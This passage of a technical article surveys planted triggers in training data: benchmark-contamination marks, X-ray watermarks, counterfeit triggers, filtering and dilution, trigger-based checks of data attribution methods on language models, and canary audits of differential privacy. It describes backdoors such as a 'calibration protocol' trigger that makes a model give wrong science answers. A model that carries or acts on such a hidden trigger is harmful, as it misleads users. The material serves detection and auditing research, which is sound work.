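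The method also works when answers are free text, provided the owner can sort them into groups. For Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, nine groups were for responses that opened with a particular phrase, such as "I love questions like this!", and the tenth was for all other responses. With eight triggers, four of the five fine-tuned models matched all eight, while Llama-2 matched four. The paper gives the false positive rate for four matches as 5.02%, but its formula gives 0.50%.

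An older contamination test, published by Oren and colleagues in 2023, also limits false accusations. According to Cheng and colleagues, it checks whether a model assigns the questions a higher probability in their published order than in other orders. The test needs those probabilities, which many companies don't reveal, and it fails if the developer shuffled the questions. DyePack needs only the model's answers, but the owner has to add the marks before release, so it can't protect benchmarks that are already public.

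Cheng and colleagues simulated all the contamination by fine-tuning models on the benchmark. They say their method also detects contamination during pretraining, but they didn't test this. The false positive rate would be the same in either case, since it depends only on the owner's draw, but the test could catch a much smaller share of the models contaminated during pretraining.

Owners also have to decide whether to tell honest users which questions are marked. Most of the marked questions have wrong answer keys, so a developer who scores a model on the whole benchmark gets a slightly wrong result. But if the owner publishes a list of the marked questions, anyone who wants to train on the benchmark can leave them out.

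### When clean models respond to the mark

DyePack's proof requires the trigger and the target to be independent. Some newer marks don't meet this condition because they use triggers designed for a particular target label.

*X-Mark* (Kulkarni, Guo and Huang, 2026) presents such a mark for chest X-rays. Hospital scans are often larger than 2,000 × 2,500 pixels, and trainers shrink them to a few hundred pixels across, which can destroy a fine pattern. X-Mark uses a neural network to generate a different faint pattern for each scan, concentrated in the chest area and designed to survive shrinking. It also uses clean-label planting.

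The mark was tested on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays, with "No Finding" as the target label. Its trigger success rate was 100%, and the p-value for a network trained on the marked data was about 10⁻⁵³. Two older marks that work well on small photographs had success rates of only 17% and 22%. The plain BadNets patch also reached 100%, but it is easy to see.

X-Mark also affected a network trained on unmarked X-rays, raising its probability of "No Finding" by 0.26 on average. The owner's test didn't flag this network (p = 0.41), but only because the margin was 0.25. The published figures imply that the margin of 0.2 used by Li, Zhu and colleagues would have given a p-value of about 0.02, leading the owner to accuse an innocent company.

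Kulkarni and colleagues think the patterns resemble features that X-ray classifiers learn anyway. The way the generator is trained is also part of the explanation. One of its goals is to make an ordinary, unmarked classifier give the target label to scans of sick patients, so its output is partly an adversarial example. Choosing the target label at random wouldn't solve this, because the owner would choose the label first and then build a pattern that pushes every network towards it.

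The paper's abstract reports a 12% lower probability of false positives than an earlier method. This figure matches the drop in the clean network's average response, from 0.29 to 0.26. It is not a measured false-positive rate, which would require testing many clean networks.

### Marks that teach a model to make mistakes

A dataset owner who plants a backdoor leaves it in the models of honest users too. Li, Zhu and colleagues call a mark harmless if it barely changes clean accuracy, but such a mark can still be dangerous. If the target label is "No Finding", for example, anyone who can add the mark to a scan can make a diagnostic model overlook a disease.

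Li, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, reduce the danger by giving each marked image a random label instead of a fixed target label, much as Gu and colleagues did in one of their road-sign attacks. The trained network then makes varied mistakes on triggered images, so an attacker can cause an error but can't choose which. The owner tests whether the trigger lowers the probability of the correct label. On CIFAR-10, that probability fell by 0.76 on average, with a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶.

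Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Domain Watermark* that unpredictable mistakes are still mistakes. They instead teach the network to correctly classify images that other networks get wrong. The owner first creates an unusual image style that keeps the content of a picture but that ordinary networks can't classify. The owner then makes small changes to some training images, without altering their labels, so that a network trained on them learns to classify images in this style. To test a suspect model, the owner checks whether it does nearly as well on images in the unusual style as on ordinary ones.

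They define harm as the share of the owner's test images that a marked network gets wrong. Success is the share that get the answer the owner planned, in per cent:

| Mark | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 harm | Tiny-ImageNet success | Tiny-ImageNet harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Random labels | 84.5 | 0.85 | 84.1 | 0.84 |
| Unusual style | 90.5 | 0.10 | 58.1 | 0.42 |

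Networks trained on unmarked data correctly classify only 13% of images in the unusual style on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Networks trained on marked data make fewer mistakes on these images.

This approach could wrongly flag a network that wasn't trained on the marked dataset. A network rarely classifies photographs with a yellow square as cats unless someone trained it to, but it could learn to classify images in an unusual style in other ways, such as by training on a larger and more varied collection. Guo and colleagues tested networks trained on the unmarked dataset and networks marked with a different style, and flagged neither. They don't report testing a much stronger network trained on other data, which is the kind most likely to be wrongly flagged.

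Radioactive data, another kind of mark covered in the survey by Li, Wang and colleagues, also keeps the labels correct and needs no trigger. The owner slightly shifts the features of some images and later uses a statistical test to look for traces of the shift in the trained model.

### Counterfeit triggers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Forging the Unforgeable* that a company can counterfeit a dataset owner's evidence. If the owner shows in court that the company's model responds to the owner's trigger, the company can present a different-looking trigger that works just as reliably. They tested six kinds of mark on two image datasets and two network designs, and the counterfeits generally produced statistical evidence as strong as the originals did. In one case, the owner's trigger succeeded 81.0% of the time and the counterfeit 86.9%.

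The company could then claim that the model's behaviour is unrelated to the owner's dataset. A test based only on a model's answers can't show which of two equally effective triggers came first.

But the counterfeit trigger doesn't explain why the model responds to the owner's trigger. Like a universal adversarial patch, it is a pattern found after training, so its success is weak evidence of anything. It casts doubt on the owner's claim only if the owner can't prove that they chose their trigger before training. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, few owners keep such proof.

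A missing record could also help a dishonest accuser, who might find a trigger that works on a finished model and claim to have planted it. The experiments didn't test this, and their counterfeiter had advantages an outsider would lack, including control of the model.

The main remedy is to register a hash of the trigger with a trusted timestamping service before releasing the dataset. The owner can reveal the trigger later, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. For a benchmark like DyePack, the hash should also cover the random targets. The owner should register only one hash per dataset. Otherwise, a dishonest owner could register a million lists of targets and reveal whichever one happened to fit a rival's model.

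Li, Liu and colleagues also suggest planting several marks with different target labels, which should make counterfeiting harder. They haven't tested their method against such a dataset.

### Filtering and dilution

A company that suspects a dataset is marked can try to remove the marked examples before training. In the same study, an existing detection method identified marked CIFAR-10 images with more than 99% accuracy for five of the six marks, and with 90.2% accuracy for the sixth, BadNets. A program may therefore easily detect marks that look natural to a person.

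Filtering has to be thorough to work. Owners in these experiments marked a tenth of the dataset, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR-10. If a filter missed a tenth of these, 500 would remain, about ten times as many as a single user needed in the deletion tests of Sommer and colleagues.

The company can also weaken triggers by continuing to train the model on clean data. The random-label mark still worked more than 55% of the time after this fine-tuning, and X-Mark was hardly affected. But Kulkarni and colleagues retrained only the final layers of the network, so the convolutional layers, which detect the pattern, did not change.

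In experiments by Sommer and colleagues, fairly strong differential privacy reduced the success of ten users with a shared trigger to the level of chance. Hu, Salcic and colleagues argue that differential privacy wouldn't defeat their test, because it hides the influence of single records and a contributor marks many, but this is too optimistic for small contributors.

Companies routinely combine many datasets, so a marked dataset can be diluted without bad intent. Cheng and colleagues tested mild dilution by mixing 1,500 marked MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 from Big-Bench-Hard. With eight triggers, the five fine-tuned models matched between five and eight of them, while the original models matched none or one. The weakest result was Gemma's five matches, which would occur in only about one clean model in 2,300.

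That mixture contained 1.6 million tokens, whereas language models now train on trillions. The number of marked documents probably matters more than their share, but even 100 were too few in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. If an owner marks a tenth of a 1,500-question benchmark and splits the marked questions among eight triggers, each trigger appears in only about 19 questions. A model that reads each question once during pretraining would probably not learn the targets. Having many copies of the benchmark on the web or using fewer triggers would improve the odds. Cheng and colleagues found that fewer triggers usually gave stronger evidence for small benchmarks, because the model saw each one more often.

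## Using planted triggers to check data attribution methods

The tests for marked datasets can show that a dataset influenced a model, but not which of its examples led to a particular answer. Data attribution methods score how much each example contributed to an answer, but these scores are hard to check because measuring an example's true effect requires retraining the model without it.

With small models, researchers can do some retraining to check attribution scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a common check, the linear datamodeling score, which tests whether attribution scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. For a language model's free text, there is usually nothing to compare the scores with. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) notes that a passage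 may combine facts and style that come from no single training example.

A planted trigger lets researchers check an attribution method against a known answer. When a triggered input gets the target label, the method should rank the planted training examples at the top.

### Three ways to score a training example

Let z be a training example, and let the query q be the test input together with the answer we want to explain. Let g(z) and g(q) be the gradients of the loss on z and q, which measure how the loss changes with each weight.

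Influence functions, an old statistical tool that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how much the loss on q would rise if z were missing and training settled again:

influence(z, q) = g(q) · H⁻¹ g(z)

H is the Hessian, which measures how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse accounts for how the other weights adjust when z is removed. The formula assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large networks. H has a row and a column for every weight, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC builds its approximation from much smaller matrices for each layer, and TRAK compresses the gradients into shorter lists of numbers.

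TracIn follows the course of training instead. It uses checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved along the way:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ η_i × g_i(z) · g_i(q)

Here η_i is the step size at checkpoint i. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on z also lowers the loss on q. Gradient similarity is the same calculation using only the final network.

Representation similarity doesn't use the loss. It compares the network's internal activity h on the two inputs:

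similarity(z, q) = h(z) · h(q) / (length of h(z) × length of h(q))

#### A small ranking

Suppose a simple classifier takes two features of a photograph as input. The first is 1 if there is a yellow square and 0 otherwise. The second is +1 if the animal looks like a cat and −1 if it looks like a dog. The training set has 900 ordinary photographs, a tenth of them mislabelled by accident, and 100 photographs of dogs with a square, of which 90 are labelled "cat" and 10 "dog". After training, the classifier gives a dog with a square a 90% probability of being a cat, and an ordinary dog 10%.

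The query is a new dog with a square and the answer "cat". In this table, TracIn uses checkpoints from the start and end of training, with a step size of 1. Similarity compares the two features directly.

| Training photograph | Similarity | TracIn | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with square, labelled "cat" | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.1 |
| Dog with square, labelled "dog" | 1.00 | −0.68 | −10 |
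| Ordinary dog, labelled "dog" | 0.71 | −0.26 | 0 |
| Ordinary cat, labelled "cat" | −0.71 | −0.26 | 0 |

Similarity gives the first two photographs the same score because it ignores labels, even though one trained the classifier to give the planted answer and the other trained it not to. TracIn and the influence function both rank the planted photograph first. Nearly all of its TracIn score, 0.50 out of 0.52, comes from the start of training. By the end, the classifier gives planted photographs their label, so their gradients are small. Gradient similarity uses only the final network, so it would have only these small gradients to compare.

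The influence function's score, divided by the number of training examples (1,000), predicts that removing one planted photograph would raise the loss on the query by 0.0011. This matches the result of retraining without the photograph, which would lower the probability of "cat" from 90/100 to 89/99, or 89.9%. Each planted photograph therefore matters little by the leave-one-out measure, but removing all 90 would make the classifier call dogs with squares "dog". The answer key describes this group effect.

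### The test of 2021

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, proposed using triggers as ground truth because they had found leave-one-out unreliable. They calculated leave-one-out scores for pairs of small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.04 on handwritten digits and 0.01 on handwritten letters, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Influence functions did no better, while TracIn's correlations were nearly 0.8 on both datasets.

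The trigger test used 1,000 training images of the digits 0 and 1, with a trigger added to 100 of the 0s and those 100 relabelled as 1s. Twenty networks were trained on this data, and each training example's scores were averaged over all 20. For triggered test images, every method compared gave the planted examples a higher average score than the ordinary ones.

The letters, from the CoMNIST dataset, were harder. Only TracIn and a method that measures the angle between final gradients still picked out the planted examples. Influence functions and the plain product of final gradients failed. Representer point selection, which weights representation similarity by the training example's error, also failed, even though its scores had agreed well between networks. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right examples.

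This test was fairly lenient. It compared groups by their average scores, so a method could pass while ranking many ordinary examples above planted ones. Every training image with the trigger was a planted example, so a method could also pass just by finding images with the trigger.

### Why similarity scores so well

Similarity methods got nearly perfect scores in later tests without such controls. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, planted BadNets triggers in 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class. Each class had its own small black-and-white pattern, and the target label was the next class in the list. For a triggered test image, each method had to find the 50 planted images from the same class. The table gives the percentage of those 50 images that each method ranked in its top 50.

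| Method | Planted images found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.1 |
| Gradient similarity | 1.0 |
| TRAK | 0.9 |
| EK-FAC | 5.8 |
| Representation similarity | 98.5 |
| Tailor and colleagues' method | 100 |

Choosing at random from the full training set would find only 0.1%. The 1.1% figure suggests that each search covered only the 5,000 or so images with one label, as in the paper's other CIFAR-10 experiment. If the test image was a cat with the cat trigger, the planted images would have been almost the only cats in that group and the only images with that trigger, so similarity would have been enough to find them.

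The winning method estimates how much more uncertain a prediction would become without a given group of examples. It doesn't use the training labels either, so it might also be poor at separating planted examples from harmless ones with the same trigger.

Li, Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast in language models in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025). They fine-tuned three models on 5,000 instructions, 5% of which began with the trigger "TY" and had answers with altered sentiment. Their method, RepT, compares examples using the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt and the gradient of that activity at the start of the answer. For all three models, every example in RepT's top ten was planted. For the gradient methods they tested against it, planted examples made up between 1% and 24% of the top ten, compared with 5% expected by chance.

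The gradient methods did much better when the planted examples contained factual errors instead of a trigger. In one test, a model was trained on 100 false statements that confused silver with sodium, mixed with 900 ordinary examples. The false statements made up 76% to 98% of the top-ten results from influence functions. A method can therefore score low on triggers and still do well on other attribution tasks.

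### A trigger that works only in some contexts

Largely the same team added the missing controls a year later. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with explanations. The trigger was a note at the end of the question announcing that a "calibration protocol" was active. It worked only if the question also began with a line saying that it came from a "Review Set". The 5,000 training examples fell into three groups:

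- 4,000 clean examples had no trigger and the correct answer. Half came from a "Review Set" and half from a "Practice Set".
- 500 planted examples had the trigger, came from a "Review Set" and ended with a wrong answer.
- 500 controls had the trigger but came from a "Practice Set" and kept the correct answer.

In one question, the model had to choose which was alive, a mug or a gorilla. The planted version kept the explanation that a mug isn't alive but gave the mug as the answer. Names such as Kappa and Sigma varied within the trigger and the context line so that the model couldn't rely on one fixed string.

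After fine-tuning, the model gave the planted answer to 80.9% of new questions that had the trigger in the right context. When the trigger appeared in the wrong context, the model answered 94.6% of questions correctly, about the same as for questions without the trigger. The model had therefore learned to respond to the combination of trigger and context, so a good attribution method should identify the planted examples and not the controls.

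#### Measuring a ranking with AUPRC

The main score is the AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It is roughly the average of the precision at each planted example, where precision is the share of planted examples among all those from the top of the ranking down to that one. If the planted examples are in positions 1, 2 and 5, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.6, and the AUPRC is 0.87. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the overall share of planted examples, which is 0.1 here.

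A method that only detects the trigger would rank the 500 planted examples and the 500 controls at the top in random order, so its AUPRC would be about 0.5. Without the controls, it would score a perfect 1.

#### Choosing what to explain

An attribution method also needs a number that stands for the model's behaviour. The usual choice is the loss averaged over the whole response. Li, Zhao and colleagues compared this with the loss on the explanation alone, the answer logit (the model's raw score for the planted answer's letter) and the answer margin (that score minus the best rival letter's). These are the AUPRC figures, averaged over three training runs:

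| Method | Response loss | Explanation loss | Answer logit | Answer margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.481 | 0.104 | 0.872 | 0.782 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.221 | 0.180 |
| TRAK | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| LESS | 0.091 | 0.088 | 0.183 | 0.207 |

LESS is another method that compares gradients. The planted and clean versions of each response differ only in one letter at the end, so a loss averaged over every word mostly measures the explanation, which is the same in both. The answer logit measures only the letter that changed.

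TracIn differs from gradient similarity mainly in using checkpoints from throughout training, and its large lead is what the cat-and-dog example would predict.

Representation similarity scored 0.492, close to the imaginary trigger detector's score, though the result varied a lot between runs. On average, its top 500 examples included 21.2% of the controls, twice as many as a random choice would. When TracIn used the answer logit, its top 500 included 84.3% of the planted examples and 0.1% of the controls.

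The query must also target the planted answer. When the researchers used TracIn to explain the correct answers to triggered questions instead, its AUPRC fell from 0.872 to 0.061.

#### Removing the examples and retraining

Li, Zhao and colleagues then removed each method's top 500 examples, a tenth of the data, and retrained the model. With TracIn and the answer logit, the trigger success rate fell from 80.9% to 5.3%, and accuracy on clean questions barely changed. Removing the 500 planted examples lowered the success rate to 5.0%, and the remaining successes are probably ordinary mistakes that happen to match the planted answer. Removing 500 random examples had no effect.

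This is direct evidence that TracIn found examples that caused the behaviour, but retraining is a coarse test of a ranking. With the answer margin, TracIn found only about 374 of the 500 planted examples, and the trigger success rate after retraining still fell to 5.1%. The remaining 126 or so were apparently too few for the network to learn the rule.

#### Other models

The comparison came out differently for one of the two other models tested:

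| Model | Trigger success | TracIn, answer logit | TracIn, response loss | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% | 0.872 | 0.481 | 0.492 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 0.855 | 0.246 | 0.258 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 0.464 | 0.115 | 0.626 |

Llama learned the trigger less well, and TracIn lost its lead over both similarity and the other gradient methods. The answer logit still worked much better than the response loss, so that finding has more support than the ranking of the methods.

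### Starting from one wrong prediction

Someone who discovers a backdoor in practice may have only one strange prediction to go on. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from that prediction and look for training examples whose influence collapses when they alter the query. Their method has four steps:

1. Use EK-FAC to estimate the influence of every training example on the wrong prediction.
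2. Alter the query by blurring, rotating or recolouring the image and pairing it with a random label.
3. Calculate the influence scores again and subtract the old scores from the new ones.
4. Repeat this with several alterations, and flag the training examples whose scores fall below a set threshold nearly every time.

Planted examples strongly support the model's original prediction, but they don't support a different label on an altered image, so their scores drop when the image and label are changed. An ordinary example's score may drop for some alterations, but rarely for nearly all of them. Changing only the label was enough to find most planted examples, but it also flagged many clean ones. Changing the image as well reduced these false alarms.

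The researchers tested the method with BadNets patches on 500 CIFAR-10 images and 350 CIFAR-100 images. Recall is the percentage of planted images that a method flagged, and precision is the percentage of flagged images that were planted.

| Method | CIFAR-10 recall | CIFAR-10 precision | CIFAR-100 recall | CIFAR-100 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 93.6 | 1.9 | 100 | 1.4 |
| EK-FAC | 67.1 | 2.8 | 70.0 | 3.2 |
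| Δ-Influence | 99.1 | 17.6 | 96.9 | 37.3 |

TRAK's high recall on CIFAR-10 is misleading, since these figures imply that it flagged about half of the training set. Δ-Influence flagged about 2,800 images, about 2,300 of them clean. That is accurate enough for repairing a network by retraining it without the flagged images, but not for accusing whoever supplied them. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, using five wrong predictions instead of one raised precision from 49.0% to 66.7%.

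### When the answer key is wrong

The answer key is correct only if every planted example contributed to the behaviour and no other example did. Li, Li and colleagues found a case that casts doubt on the first condition. In an attack called Witches' Brew, the attacker makes faint changes to correctly labelled images so that the network misclassifies one particular test image. Δ-Influence flagged only 19.4% of the 500 planted images on CIFAR-10, a low score against the answer key, but retraining without those flagged images stopped the attack. When the researchers instead removed the other 80.6%, the attack still succeeded every time.

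They conclude that only a few planted images caused the effect. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair. At a precision of 3.3%, the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, while the other set contained none. Removing that many clean images could by itself change how a network classifies a single picture. Removing only those clean images would have tested this.

The second assumption fails when a model needs ordinary examples to learn the trigger, as in the digit experiment of Clarke and colleagues. They found the same effect with bird names. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got a name that has gone out of use since the 19th century. The model then rarely wrote like someone from that century, even for Michael. After they added 20,000 examples in which other users got modern names, it wrote that way in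 71.9% of its answers to Michael. Removing those ordinary examples would remove most of the effect, yet an attribution method that ranked them highly would get a lower score.

### From planted clusters to ordinary influence

Planted examples form a tight cluster, while ordinary influence is often spread over thousands of examples that have little in common. A method that is good at finding clusters may therefore be poor at finding diffuse influence, and vice versa.

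Tailor and colleagues found evidence that a method that does better on the trigger test can do worse on ordinary predictions. In a second experiment on CIFAR-10, without triggers, they removed the training images that each method ranked highest for a correct prediction, retrained the network, and checked whether the prediction was now wrong. TRAK, which had found less than 1% of the planted images in the trigger test, did almost as well as their own methods. Representation similarity, which had found nearly all of the planted images, did worse than TRAK.

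The experiments on ScienceQA are consistent with this. Li, Zhao and colleagues assigned wrong answers to 500 scattered questions, without a trigger. Representation similarity had an AUPRC of 0.100 for finding them, no better than chance. Adding information about the error on each training example and about the answer to be explained raised the AUPRC to 0.984. Similarity had done better on the trigger task because the planted examples shared something visible.

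Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on ordinary text instead of planted wrong answers. They chose a grammatical feature, such as the agreement in "The boy hurt himself", and removed every sentence containing it from the training text. They trained one language model on the full text and another on the filtered text, then checked whether only the first had learned the feature. If so, influence functions applied to the first model should trace the feature to the removed sentences. They did the same with facts, such as which city is a country's capital.

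The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average but often lacked the feature in question. A sentence can share vocabulary or structure with the query without illustrating the rule. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work on much larger models, where documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Filtering is slower than planting a trigger because it requires a second training run, and it works only for features that a program can find in the text. It can also fail to establish which training examples a model learned a feature from. Some studies have found that language models still learn a construction after researchers remove every instance of it, because the models learn the same pattern from related constructions.

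## Measuring how much a few records can leak

A privacy auditor plants a few records in the training data and measures how reliably an outsider can tell from the trained model that they were there. The auditor then compares the result with a mathematical limit that the training method is supposed to guarantee.

### Differential privacy

The limit comes from differential privacy. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set O of possible results,

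P(A(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in O) + δ

The probabilities come from the randomness of training. If δ is zero, ε = 0.1 means that adding or removing one record makes any result at most 1.11 times as likely. With ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times. Suppose an outsider starts by giving a record a 50% chance of being in the data. After seeing the model, the outsider can guess correctly whether the record was included with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.97% for ε = 8.

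The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes each training step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient separately for each example in the batch.
2. Clip it: if the gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise in proportion to C.
4. Update the weights with the result.

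Clipping limits how far one example can move the weights, and the noise hides the movement that remains. A calculation over all the training steps gives a provable upper bound on the procedure's ε.

More noise lowers ε but makes the model less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10 in which the best accuracy was only 60% at ε ≈ 1, and exceeding 80% required ε ≈ 8. Developers therefore often accept a large ε and hope that the calculation is too pessimistic. An audit checks this by looking for a lower bound on ε.

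### From error rates to a lower bound

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used planted records to measure how much a few records can leak. The auditor trains many models on an ordinary dataset and many others on the same dataset with k planted records. The auditor then gives each model the trigger, measures its loss on the planted answer, and flags the model if the loss is below a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of models trained with planted records that the auditor flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among the other models.

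Let O be the set of models that the auditor would flag. With one planted record and δ = 0, the definition gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR, and therefore ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR)

With k planted records, the auditor can get from one dataset to the other by changing one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so TPR ≤ e^(kε) × FPR and

ε ≥ ln(TPR/FPR) / k

Suppose the auditor flags 90% of the models with planted records and 5% of those without, a ratio of 18. If one record produced this difference, ε is at least ln 18, or 2.89, but if it took four, the lower bound is only a quarter of that, or 0.72. Planting more records makes the trigger easier to learn, but with four records the auditor would need a ratio of about 105,000 to get the same bound that a ratio of 18 gives with one.

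The definition also covers models that the auditor doesn't flag, which gives a second bound, ln((1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)) / k. The auditor uses the larger of the two bounds. Here the second is ln(0.95/0.10) = 2.25 for one record, so the auditor uses the first, 2.89. For a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 40%, the second bound is larger, at 1.10 compared with 0.69.

### Why the estimate needs confidence intervals and delta

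As in the deletion test, the auditor has to use cautious limits instead of the measured rates: a lower limit for the TPR and an upper limit for the FPR. Otherwise, if the test gives no false positives on 100 models trained without the planted records, the formula gives an infinite ε, even though the true FPR might be 1% or 2%.

With 100 models in each group, 90 true positives and five false positives, the 95% confidence limits are about 82% for the true positive rate (lower) and 11% for the false positive rate (upper). Using these limits instead of the observed rates reduces the lower bound on ε for one record from 2.89 to 1.99. With 1,000 models in each group and the same observed rates, the bound is 2.60. The number of models also limits how high the bound can be. With 500 in each group and 99% confidence, a test that made no mistakes would show only that ε is at least 4.54.

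The auditor must also choose the threshold without looking at the models used for the final count. Jagielski and colleagues trained 1,000 extra models for this, but many later auditors tried several thresholds on the same models and reported the best result. This favours thresholds that did well by luck. In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026), Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues recalculated earlier audits with valid methods and got bounds 5% to 93% smaller. The uncorrected audits had exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed.

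DP-SGD also needs a positive δ, because Gaussian noise occasionally produces results that are much more likely with a record than without it. The δ in the definition is an allowance for these rare results. For one record, as *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives, the bound becomes

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

A typical δ of 0.00001 hardly changes the example above, but it matters when the auditor relies on rare events. If the TPR were 0.00002 and the FPR 0.000001, allowing for δ would reduce the bound from 3.0 to 2.3. For several records, the allowance grows with k and ε, so the auditor has to solve for ε numerically.

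### Why clipping weakens a BadNets trigger

Jagielski and colleagues first tried an ordinary BadNets trigger, a 5 × 5 white square in the corner of Fashion-MNIST images. The best lower bound was only 0.11, even when they clipped the gradients without adding noise, a setting with no privacy guarantee.

In logistic regression, the simple classifier used earlier for the cats and dogs, a planted example produces a large gradient because its label is wrong. Clipping limits the length of every gradient to C, which removes much of this effect. Much of the remaining gradient comes from the ordinary picture around the square. Ordinary gradients already vary a lot in those directions, so the planted example's effect is hard to distinguish from that variation.

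An alternative attack, ClipBKD, concentrates the planted record's effect on the model where it is easiest to detect. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to find the direction in which the training data vary least. The planted record is a pattern along that direction, scaled to about the same size as an ordinary example and given the label that a model considers least likely. If ordinary data vary by 10 units in one direction and by 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 unit is hard to detect in the first but is ten times the normal variation in the second.

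The auditor inserts k copies of this record and later tests the model on it. The record works as a trigger for the audit, but it isn't a patch that someone could add to any photograph.

The experiments used images of T-shirts and trousers from Fashion-MNIST, images of aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, and shopping records from Purchase-100. The researchers trained logistic regression and a small two-layer network on each dataset. For the network on Purchase-100, ClipBKD gave a lower bound of 0.46, which was 8.7 times smaller than the theoretical limit of 4. A membership inference attack on unaltered records gave a lower bound of 0.04.

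Much of the gap depended on the network's starting weights, which are normally random. These are the results for the two-layer network on Fashion-MNIST with C = 1:

| Theoretical limit on ε | Lower bound, same starting weights | Lower bound, random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
| None (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 |

Random starting weights make the models differ more, which makes the effect of the planted records harder to detect. Each figure is the best result from four audits, which used one, two, four and eight planted records. Each audit had at most a 1% chance of overstating ε, so the chance that the best result overstates it could be as high as 4%.

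### Planting gradients instead of records

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, got much closer to the theoretical limit. They inserted a gradient, rather than a record, directly into training. This gradient was zero for every weight except one, where it equaled C, the maximum gradient length. They also recorded the noisy gradient at every step and measured how closely it matched the inserted one. Each step gave a separate observation, so the audit needed two training runs instead of thousands.

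They also used the fact that the noise is Gaussian. If the scores with and without the planted gradient follow two bell curves of the same width, one pair of error rates determines the distance between them, in standard deviations:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) + Φ⁻¹(TPR)

For a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, this is 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.93. The auditor can then calculate both rates at stricter thresholds without measuring them. At four standard deviations, the FPR would be 0.003% and the TPR 14%, which gives a bound of 8.4. The best threshold gives a bound of about 16 for δ = 0.00001, whereas the simple formula gave 2.89 from the same 90% and 5% rates. Without the bell-curve assumption, the auditor would need an enormous number of observations to measure such rare false positives.

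On CIFAR-10, with a theoretical limit of 8, this method gave a lower bound of about 7.1. The limit is therefore fairly close to what an attacker can achieve if they see every update and insert a gradient. The 7.1 may be somewhat too high, because Nasr and colleagues chose thresholds on the same observations they used to compute the bound, which they acknowledged is not strictly valid. When the attacker planted an image instead and saw only the finished model, the bound was about 1.6.

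### Auditing with one training run

Training a large model even twice may be too expensive. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski introduced an audit that needs only one training run. As *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) explains, the auditor prepares many records and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in training. The auditor then guesses which records were included, with the option to skip doubtful ones, and counts the correct guesses.

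Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 900 are right. With δ = 0, no guess can be right with probability above e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so 90% accuracy suggests that ε is at least ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, before allowing for chance. The scores aren't independent, because they all come from the same model, but Steinke and colleagues proved a bound that holds anyway.

Turning each score into a yes-or-no guess discards information. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead fit one bell curve to the scores of the included records and another to those of the excluded ones. They planted 5,000 gradients in one CIFAR-10 training run, which reduced the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. Their lower bound was 6.65, against a theoretical limit of 8. The method of Steinke and colleagues gave 3.33, and a later one by Mahloujifar and colleagues gave 4.70.

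### How an audit exposes a broken guarantee

A differential privacy guarantee covers every dataset, every record and every way of examining the result, so a single counterexample disproves it. If a developer claims ε = 8 and a valid audit shows that ε is at least 9, then the proof or the program is wrong, barring the small chance of error that the auditor allowed.

Programming mistakes are a realistic reason for this. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately introduced three into training that was supposed to have ε = 8:

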